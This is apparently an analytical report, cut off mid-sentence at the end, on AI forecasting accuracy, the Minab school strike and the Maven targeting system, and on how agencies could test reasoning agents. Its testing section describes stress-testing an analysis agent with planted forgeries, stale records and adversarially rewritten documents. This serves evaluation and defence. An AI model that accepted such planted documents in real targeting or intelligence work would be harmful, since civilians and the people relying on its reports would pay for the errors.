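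The most likely cause is a web page that its publisher updated without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in ordinary search engines. One search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Search rankings can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 favoured results about US politics, although the date only acquired that meaning in 2021.

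A small leak of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would give 40% to an event that later happened, but a trace of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a drop of 75%. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and also show that a common check for leaks, which compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, is unreliable. Four of five leading models failed a version of this check on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers. They failed because models have more information about the period close to their cutoff.

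Filters reduce leaks of later information but do not eliminate them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that searches the web in rounds, with a second model screening out pages that contain later information. An audit by another model flagged 1.5% of the results that passed the screen, but they turned up in searches for 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the agent had searched the web.

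### Where the models judged well and badly

The war study's own score, 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration. In the ten-question example, it would give the cautious forecaster 0.58 and the overconfident one 0.68, reversing the Brier ranking. The Brier scores below are calculated from the study's results for each question.

| Model | Study's score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
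|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All five models did better than a forecaster who always says 50%. No human experts answered the same questions, so the scores do not show how the models compare with analysts.

The models did best on economic effects, averaging 0.79 on the study's measure. They averaged 0.67 on both the spread of the war to other countries and the behaviour of Iran's leaders. The researchers conclude that models are better at following chains of economic cause and effect than at judging political intentions. But the economic questions may also have been easier. One was whether countries that import energy would look for other suppliers after Qatar stopped producing gas.

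The models' worst shared mistake was to give an average probability of 82% that Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons. Iran had not withdrawn when the researchers scored the answers. The estimate seems to rest on the assumption that a government under attack would abandon its treaties, although leaving them would have had serious diplomatic consequences.

Models also gave different weight to the same news. Gemini put the chance of direct British involvement at 65%, citing opposition politicians' demands for it. Claude put it at 18%, noting that Britain had declined to join the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

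Some of the models' forecasts were inconsistent with each other. On 27 February, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran and a 60% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. For all five models, the two probabilities added up to between 126% and 140%. The outcomes are not strict opposites, but they overlap too little to explain such totals. Each model received the questions separately, so it could not check one answer against the other. An agency could find such inconsistencies before any outcome is known by asking related questions and comparing the answers.

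### A new story with much the same timetable

One of the broad questions asked how the conflict would end, and when. The researchers summarised GPT-5.4's answers in three periods:

| Period | Near term | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February | Tactical de-escalation in 1–4 weeks | Interim framework in 1–3 months |
| 1–3 March | Forced informal pause in 1–3 weeks | Fragile stability in 1–3 months |
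| 6 March | First meaningful de-escalation in 2–4 weeks | Frozen conflict |

Before the strikes, GPT-5.4 predicted a limited nuclear deal brokered by Oman. Once the war began, the models predicted that military pressure would force Iran to negotiate. After attacks on energy sites and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, they predicted that exhaustion would bring a pause. GPT-5.4's explanation changed completely, but its near-term estimate stayed at a few weeks. Someone reading only the explanations would greatly overestimate how much the new reports had changed the forecast.

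The later expectation of a frozen conflict fits what followed better than the hope of a quick deal does. On 27 April the White House was still examining an Iranian proposal to unblock the strait, according to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* found no sign that economic pressure had changed some top officials' opposition to concessions.

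### Comparisons with expert forecasters

Live tournaments avoid most leaks because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran one from 7 January to 15 April 2026 that compared a team of the best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team's average score was −1.25, where a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap could be due to chance. The bots had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot in 2026.

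ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's later article, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and combines forecasts from several models.

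The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a human score from 2024 cannot show who would forecast better today. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

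About half the benchmark's score comes from prediction-market questions, where a system can start from the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price they were given. An intelligence agency's agent will often have no such price to start from.

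### More searches and more runs

Searching repeatedly helps when it brings in new evidence. *FutureSim* (2026) replayed the news day by day to an agent running on GPT-5.5 and graded its forecasts with the Brier skill score, which is negative when forecasts are worse than a simple baseline. The agent scored far below zero with a single search query and much higher when it searched in rounds. But when the researchers froze the news on the first day and let the agent keep updating its forecasts, it became increasingly confident without learning anything, and its score again fell below zero. Extra passes over the same documents can therefore make forecasts worse.

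What the agent searches for also matters. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two methods on 37 events from the betting site Polymarket. When GPT-5.4 first built a simple numerical model and then searched for the information that model required, it averaged 11.7 searches and a Brier score of 0.080. When it searched freely and built the model afterwards, it averaged 23.9 searches and scored 0.088. With so few events, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra searches did not visibly improve accuracy.

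Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the summary added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not help GPT-5.4.

In one run, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50%, then lowered its estimate to 5%, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the estimate to 65% after learning that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it, and kept it there through several inconclusive searches. The agent had also found that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, but it did not give this proper weight until it submitted its final answer of 28%. The site did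 not make the change in time.

The other four runs on this question missed that point and averaged about 64%. The average of all five was 57%, which was worse than the best run but better than the other four. Nobody knows in advance which run will be best, and the Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores. Over 400 questions, Murphy's results improved as he averaged more runs. Metaculus found something similar with different bots. Teams of two to ten scored about −2 against the professionals, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

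### One war and short deadlines

The war study produced 210 scored forecasts, but they all cover about a week of one war. Many of the outcomes were connected, because a wider war makes closed airspace, attacks on tankers, evacuations and higher gas prices all more likely. A model that always expects escalation would do well on this set but badly in a crisis that ended in talks.

Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting benchmarks. A forecaster who treated one result of the 2024 US presidential election as certain would have done very well or very badly on questions about politics in 2025. If many systems make such bold bets, a lucky one is likely to rank first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing each system over several separate periods, which for war forecasts would mean several crises, including some that ended peacefully.

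Tests also tend to use questions that resolve quickly. The shortest forecasts in the war study covered a week, and the Metaculus questions all resolved by May. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from a database of armed conflict and followed fixed templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. A minister is more likely to ask whether a neighbour will seek a nuclear weapon within five years. An agency can check such a judgment earlier by also asking for forecasts of events that should come first, such as inspectors reporting a certain level of uranium enrichment by June.

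## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were attacking an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. They planned their attacks with the Maven Smart System, software that shows intelligence from many sources on one screen and can suggest targets. Officials have blamed old records, hurried review and too much trust in AI, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

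### The death toll

According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was closing early because of the war, and parents had half an hour or less to collect their children before the first missile hit. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute later. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many outlets call it a girls' school.

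Published tolls for the Minab school strike differ. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, quoted early figures from Iranian state media. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported a later count by a UN fact-finding mission.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
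|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN quoted them | At least 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor described 168 as an earlier count of all the dead, so state media may have mistaken a total for the number of children. His own count consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars identified all 157 of its victims by name. The UN mission's figures match exactly, but this is independent confirmation only if the mission did not use the same lists. Early American reports ranged from at least 165 dead, in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), to at least 175, in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

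### What is established

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound. The UN mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which is running the war, has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

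Satellite pictures also show that the site had changed long before the war. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises the images that CNN examined. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 people appeared to be playing in the yard.

The school appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), so finding it did not require secret intelligence.

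### What officials have said about the unreleased review

A general from outside Central Command investigated the strike and submitted a first version of the findings in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept the report. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) described the state of the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* for *Newsweek*.

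Almost everything known about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts fit together, but readers can't tell how many different people are behind them, so some of the agreement may be circular reporting. Together they describe five failures:

1. **An old record.** Central Command made the target coordinates from outdated information about the base. The base belonged to the IRGC's navy, and Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.
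2. **A lost correction.** An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, which those planning the strike missed because the systems were not connected. The Decoder attributes this to the *Los Angeles Times*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) has what may be another version of the same story, in which a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes but the finding never reached the target database.
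3. **Warnings that commanders bypassed.** Two target databases indicated that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Leaders were demanding targets quickly, so analysts first updated the most threatening ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some lower-priority entries were still ten years old when the war began. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders had gone ahead for "expediency", as Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported in July.
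4. **A recommendation from Maven.** Bloomberg's September investigation, as EconoTimes summarises it, found that the school site was still an IRGC facility in military records and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. People involved in the review said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in such recommendations.
5. **A missing check.** Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

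*Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that the military had not updated its satellite images in time.

The claim about the outdated record is better supported than the claim about trust in AI. Several outlets reported it, and the satellite images are consistent with it. The claim about trust in AI depends on what people involved in the review thought of their colleagues. No published document shows what the staff saw on their screens, how long they spent on this target or what they would have done without Maven.

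### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military units, and the data company Palantir became its main contractor after Google withdrew. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the resulting software. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

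A targeting task can go through these steps:

1. Computer-vision models search images and video for objects such as vehicles, and mark possible targets with a yellow box.
2. The system puts these detections on a map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
3. A person checks the labels and selects a target.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, taking account of distance, time and fuel.
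5. The person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Before Maven, targeting staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as had been possible before.

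CSIS argues that this speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is more plausible for time saved moving data than for time saved checking it. If 20 people worked around the clock, for example, they would have 480 hours a day, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, including a look at recent images. Planners can prepare many targets in advance, and Central Command's staffing for this task is not public, but adding targets without adding reviewers leaves less time for each.

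### What language models reportedly add

Maven's language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary words. A former technology chief for the project said the models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official credited the models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed, though no public measurement supports this figure.

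The model at the start of the war was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times says that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Air Force Times describes a much larger role, in which it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. These accounts could all be true of different parts of the system, but they imply very different amounts of influence over what the military attacks. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* reports that the Pentagon told its units in March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so a different model may do this work now.

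### What is still unknown

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site but did not explain how. The software might have selected it from thousands of entries, given it a high rank, or merely displayed a target that planners had chosen years before. It is also not publicly known whether a language model read or summarised anything about the site, or whether Maven showed its users the databases' warnings. In May, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* described AI's role in the strike as unclear, and later reporting has only partly clarified it.

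No public evidence shows that an iterative reasoning agent was used on this target. Maven includes a tool called Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants, but nothing published connects them to Minab. The strike is therefore evidence about stale records and hurried review rather than iterative agents. It still shows how errors propagate, since one wrong label led to a recommendation, a set of coordinates and an attack.

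The rate of such mistakes is also unknown. US forces had struck about 13,000 targets after a month. Cooper said that Central Command had not investigated any other allegations of civilian harm, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Without such investigations, nobody can tell whether the true rate is as low as one confirmed error among 13,000 targets would suggest.

### The case that people were to blame

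Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view is consistent with Cooper's statement that people always decide what to shoot, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack.

Citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti makes the stronger claim that human failures are enough to explain the strike. The IRGC compound was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, probably from a list the military had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images if anything looked odd. It is unclear whether anyone did. On this view, more AI might have prevented the strike,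 since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

The United States has also made comparable mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

Human failures explain how the school got onto the target list. Its record was out of date before Maven existed, and any planner who relied on it would have aimed at the wrong building. Those failures explain less fully why nobody removed the school from the list. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. If US forces had been able to hit only 100 targets on the first day, they might have left a low-priority naval site for later, giving analysts time to update its entry. This is speculation, but it shows how software can contribute to a mistake by speeding up targeting, even if the software itself makes no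 error.

Knowing who gave the order is therefore less informative than it seems, because a person makes the final decision whether they check the target carefully or approve it in seconds.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Both could have happened at Minab if reviewers trusted a recommendation to attack the site and took the absence of an alert as a sign that no civilians were there.

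In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore make some users more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

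Training did not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice in a smaller trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received accurate advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnosing written cases, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases. The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

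Neither experiment involved military targeting staff, who have more training and work under more pressure. The experiments make the officials' complaint about overconfidence plausible but do not confirm it. To show automation bias at Minab, investigators would need evidence that staff checked Maven's recommendations less thoroughly than they would have checked the same recommendations from a colleague.

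In the Minab case, even a reviewer with no special trust in machines could easily have counted an IRGC label in the database and a recommendation from Maven as two separate reasons to attack. If Maven recommended the site because of the label, the recommendation was not independent evidence.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. In his view, AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster, and the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

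### Central Command's response

The military was slow to make full use of what it learned from Minab. Analysts normally assess the damage from an important strike in three stages. The first two, completed within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources blamed "damage control" and said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while strikes on Iran continued. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

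By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for updating targets before an attack. No published test shows how many mistaken targets the new checks would catch.

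### When a second reader of the same record helps

Officials partly blame the failure on overreliance on AI, and Central Command has responded by using more AI. This may be sensible, depending on what information the checking system can access.

A checker that reads only the target's record can notice an old date or two entries that disagree, but not a fence that the record doesn't mention. Singh and Pawar's reviewers had the same limitation when they looked for wrong figures without the company filings. At Minab, the database had already issued the kind of warnings that such a checker is best at producing, and commanders went ahead anyway. Another warning about the same date would have added little unless it had stopped the strike until someone resolved it.

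A simple calculation shows how much a shared record matters. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of the civilian sites on a target list. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same site only 1% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose that 5% of the civilian sites have a wrong label that neither check can detect, because both rely on the same record. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining sites to have the same overall miss rate of 10%. The share that gets past both is:

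0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

The second check cuts the misses by about half rather than nine-tenths. A third check using the same record would barely help, because it would also miss the 5% with wrong labels.

New evidence can remove that floor. A current satellite image could have shown the fence and the playground, and a search of business listings could have turned up the school, even if the same model read everything. Using a different model adds little independence if it has only the old entry. Many civilian buildings have no listing, and an adversary could list a barracks as a school, so public information is most useful as a reason to hold off on striking a target until someone has looked at a recent image.

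A checker must also be selective enough for people to act on its alerts. If most of the records carried a warning in February, a hurried analyst could not have used the warnings to decide which sites to examine first. An alert that a particular building has a new wall, its own entrance and a play area is much more useful.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it correctly flags a listed military base as a school but nobody updates the entry, the next system to read that entry will still retrieve the military base label.

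## The evidence needed before use in high-stakes decisions

Four months after the Minab strike, CIA director John Ratcliffe told a technology conference in Washington that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*).

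His case rests partly on how slowly the CIA used to adopt technology. Buying a new tool could take 24 months and the security assessment at least nine more, so the technology was out of date when it arrived. The CIA has since made nearly 400 purchases in six months. The earlier delays are a good argument for buying faster, but buying an agent quickly does little to show how often it is wrong or how far to trust its conclusions. An agency also has to notice its mistakes before it can correct them.

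### The dispute over pace

In April, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that AI had recently generated an intelligence report for the first time in the agency's history, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He described AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment, and compare drafts with the profession's standards. He expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. Ellis said the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them, but an analyst who starts from a machine's draft of the key judgments has already received a suggested answer.

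The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI for the narrower purpose of helping analysts sift very large collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). An NSA official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* said the agency wants access to every model but does not intend to replace its analysts. NSA staff also give final approval that the agency's AI systems comply with the law, but legal compliance does not show that the systems' answers are correct.

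Intelligence officers disagree about the pace of adoption, as two September 2026 articles in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, show. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they know it. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson of the Office of Naval Intelligence writes that software that rewards speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If so, a short trial could miss their effects.

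In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers entrust observation and interpretation to people who can go where they cannot. An agency that uses a reasoning agent delegates part of that work a second time. The decision-maker can't check the agent, so the agency has to be able to vouch for it.

Few of the critics want agencies to stop using AI. *Studies in Intelligence* also published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), which warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. In their survey, Palmieri and colleagues would limit AI mainly to collection and triage for now. The main disagreement is about how much an agency should know about an agent's errors before relying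 on it.

### What the rules say about testing

The main US text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and from several suppliers. It also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and defines the qualities a system should have. These include reliability, the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, even those the system was not intended for.

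The memo sets no acceptable failure rate and no minimum number of tests. It leaves the details to later documents. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The methods can be classified, so outsiders may never see all of them. The memo also plans a testing range for national security AI, if money is available.

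In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials assess the memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that the Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new approach moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a term of the contract. Nguyen supports this change but says a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the new policy.

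Other readers disagree about the memo's direction. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the memo of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memo and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution.

According to Defense One (2026), that order directs agencies to create classified tests for advanced hacking ability, and developers may volunteer their models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. These tests address a different risk and may not reveal whether a model invents sources.

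How much people must be involved is also unsettled. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that the memo does not answer this directly. It cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's revised principles envision AI starting an action while people monitor it, whereas until now a person has started it.

The Alan Turing Institute in Britain has studied AI assurance, the work of checking that a system does what its owner says it does. In *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) used interviews and focus groups to describe assurance in national security, defence and policing. They conclude that several factors limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. An agency that wants outside testers may therefore have trouble finding them.

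### One decision and a tolerable error

An agent's error rates vary with the decision it supports, so a test has to start from one specific decision. For example, an agent might review a list of military targets and report whether each site is still in military use, and a commander might use its answers to decide which sites stay on the list. If the agent wrongly confirms a site that has become civilian, the resulting strike may kill people. If it wrongly rejects a military site, a threat may remain in place. The person responsible for the strikes should set a separate limit for each kind of error before anyone sees the test results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rates the agent achieved.

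An error rate is easier to judge when converted into a number of errors. If 50 of the 1,000 sites on each list have become civilian, an agent that wrongly confirms 1% of those 50 will leave an average of one civilian site for every two lists. At 0.1%, it will leave one for every 20 lists. A commander might find even the lower rate unacceptable without a separate check on each site.

### A collection with known answers

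The testers then need cases whose answers they know but which are new to both the model and its developers. Famous cases are unsuitable because the answers, such as the fact that Curveball was lying, are probably in any large model's training data. An agency could use closed cases that never became public, although the accepted answer is sometimes wrong, and agencies are more likely to close the cases they were able to solve. It could also have analysts write new cases, whose answers would be certain, but invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones, like the training dossiers that always contained a plot.

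Each case is more informative in several versions, with one change at a time:

| Change to the collection | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches the known answer and cites the evidence for it |
| Testers add an out-of-date record | Keeps its answer and mentions the conflict and the dates |
| Testers add four rewritten copies of one report | Becomes no more confident |
| Testers add a forged document | Keeps its answer, or warns that the answer depends on a doubtful document |
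| Testers add a surprising but genuine report | Changes its estimate |
| Testers remove the decisive document | Becomes less confident, or declines to answer and names the gap |

The surprising but genuine report is there to catch an agent that ignores everything new.

A fixed set of forgeries tests only whether the agent can detect those documents, but a real adversary would study the agent and try again. One team should therefore write new forgeries after watching how the agent handled the last ones. Testers must also keep some cases sealed until the end so that developers cannot tune the agent to them.

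### Checking claims, and checking the checker

A correct conclusion can rest on false claims, so testers should also compare each claim in a report with its sources. They should include the judgments marked "likely" or "probably", which the audit of research agents left out, and check whether the evidence justifies that degree of likelihood. They also need a list of facts that a competent assessment would mention, because an agent could otherwise score well by saying very little.

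A hundred reports may contain thousands of claims, which is why testers usually have a language model do the grading. This model judge makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 80% of unsupported claims but also flags 3% of supported ones. If 5% of an agent's claims are unsupported, the judge will flag:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.069, or 6.9%

If a better agent has only 1% unsupported claims, the judge will flag:

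0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%

The better agent makes one-fifth as many errors as the other agent, but its error rate as measured by the judge is more than half the other agent's. Most of the claims the judge flags in the better agent's reports are false alarms.

Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

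For the better agent, this gives (0.038 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 0.01, as it should. But if the testers put the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 3%, the formula would give a negative number. To measure a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,100 supported claims that people had already checked.

Those claims must also resemble the ones in real use. The audit's claim checker did worse on scientific claims than on statements about Wikipedia topics, and it might do worse still on intercepts or informants' reports. A judge built on the same model as the agent needs extra scrutiny because it may share the agent's mistakes. People should review every claim the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, since only that sample can show what it misses.

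The CIA's planned AI coworkers would judge drafts against tradecraft standards. Individual human raters apply those standards unreliably, so testers should compare each tool's ratings with the combined ratings of a group of people.

### Declining, estimating and repeating

Testers should report how often an agent answers as well as how often its answers are right. An agent that answers 40% of questions with very few errors could be valuable if analysts handle the rest. Testers can measure this tradeoff by raising the confidence an agent needs before it answers and plotting the error rate at each level. If the error rate hardly falls as the agent answers fewer questions, its confidence doesn't help analysts decide which answers to trust.

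Testing calibration takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose an agent calls 40 judgments "almost certain", which should mean at least 95% likely, and is wrong about three of them. Its accuracy of 92.5% looks too low, but an agent that was right 95% of the time would make at least three errors in about a third of such tests. With 30 errors in 400 judgments, the accuracy is the same, but an agent that was right 95% of the time would make that many errors in only about 2% of tests. Testers can add the Brier score, which also rewards an agent for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

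Evaluators also need to run each question several times. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguishes the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. Suppose two agents each give the right answer in 80% of runs. One is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of being right on every question, so it would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

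Running an agent several times on the same question exposes mistakes that vary between runs, but not mistakes that the agent repeats every time. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to involve an analyst, but agreement does little to justify leaving one out.

Testers should repeat the paired-framing test as well, with requests that favour opposite answers.

### Errors by number of passes

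*Risks and Controls* states that agents struggle most with work that nobody can check quickly, partly because early errors compound with each later step. To find out whether more passes help or harm, testers have to compare the same agent's results on the same questions at different pass limits, such as one, three, ten and thirty.

Comparing an agent's long runs with its short ones would be a misleading test of whether extra passes improve its answers. An agent usually takes more passes on harder questions, so its long runs would contain more errors even if every extra pass had improved the answer.

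The one-pass baseline should get about as much computing time as the agent, perhaps by answering several times and combining the results. Otherwise, some of the agent's advantage may come from the extra computation rather than from revising its searches. At each limit on the number of passes, testers can count correct conclusions, unsupported claims, earlier mistakes the agent has corrected and true facts it has dropped. If correct conclusions level off after ten passes while unsupported claims keep rising, the agent should stop at ten.

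Testers can also plant a false sentence in the agent's notes and see whether extra passes remove it.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

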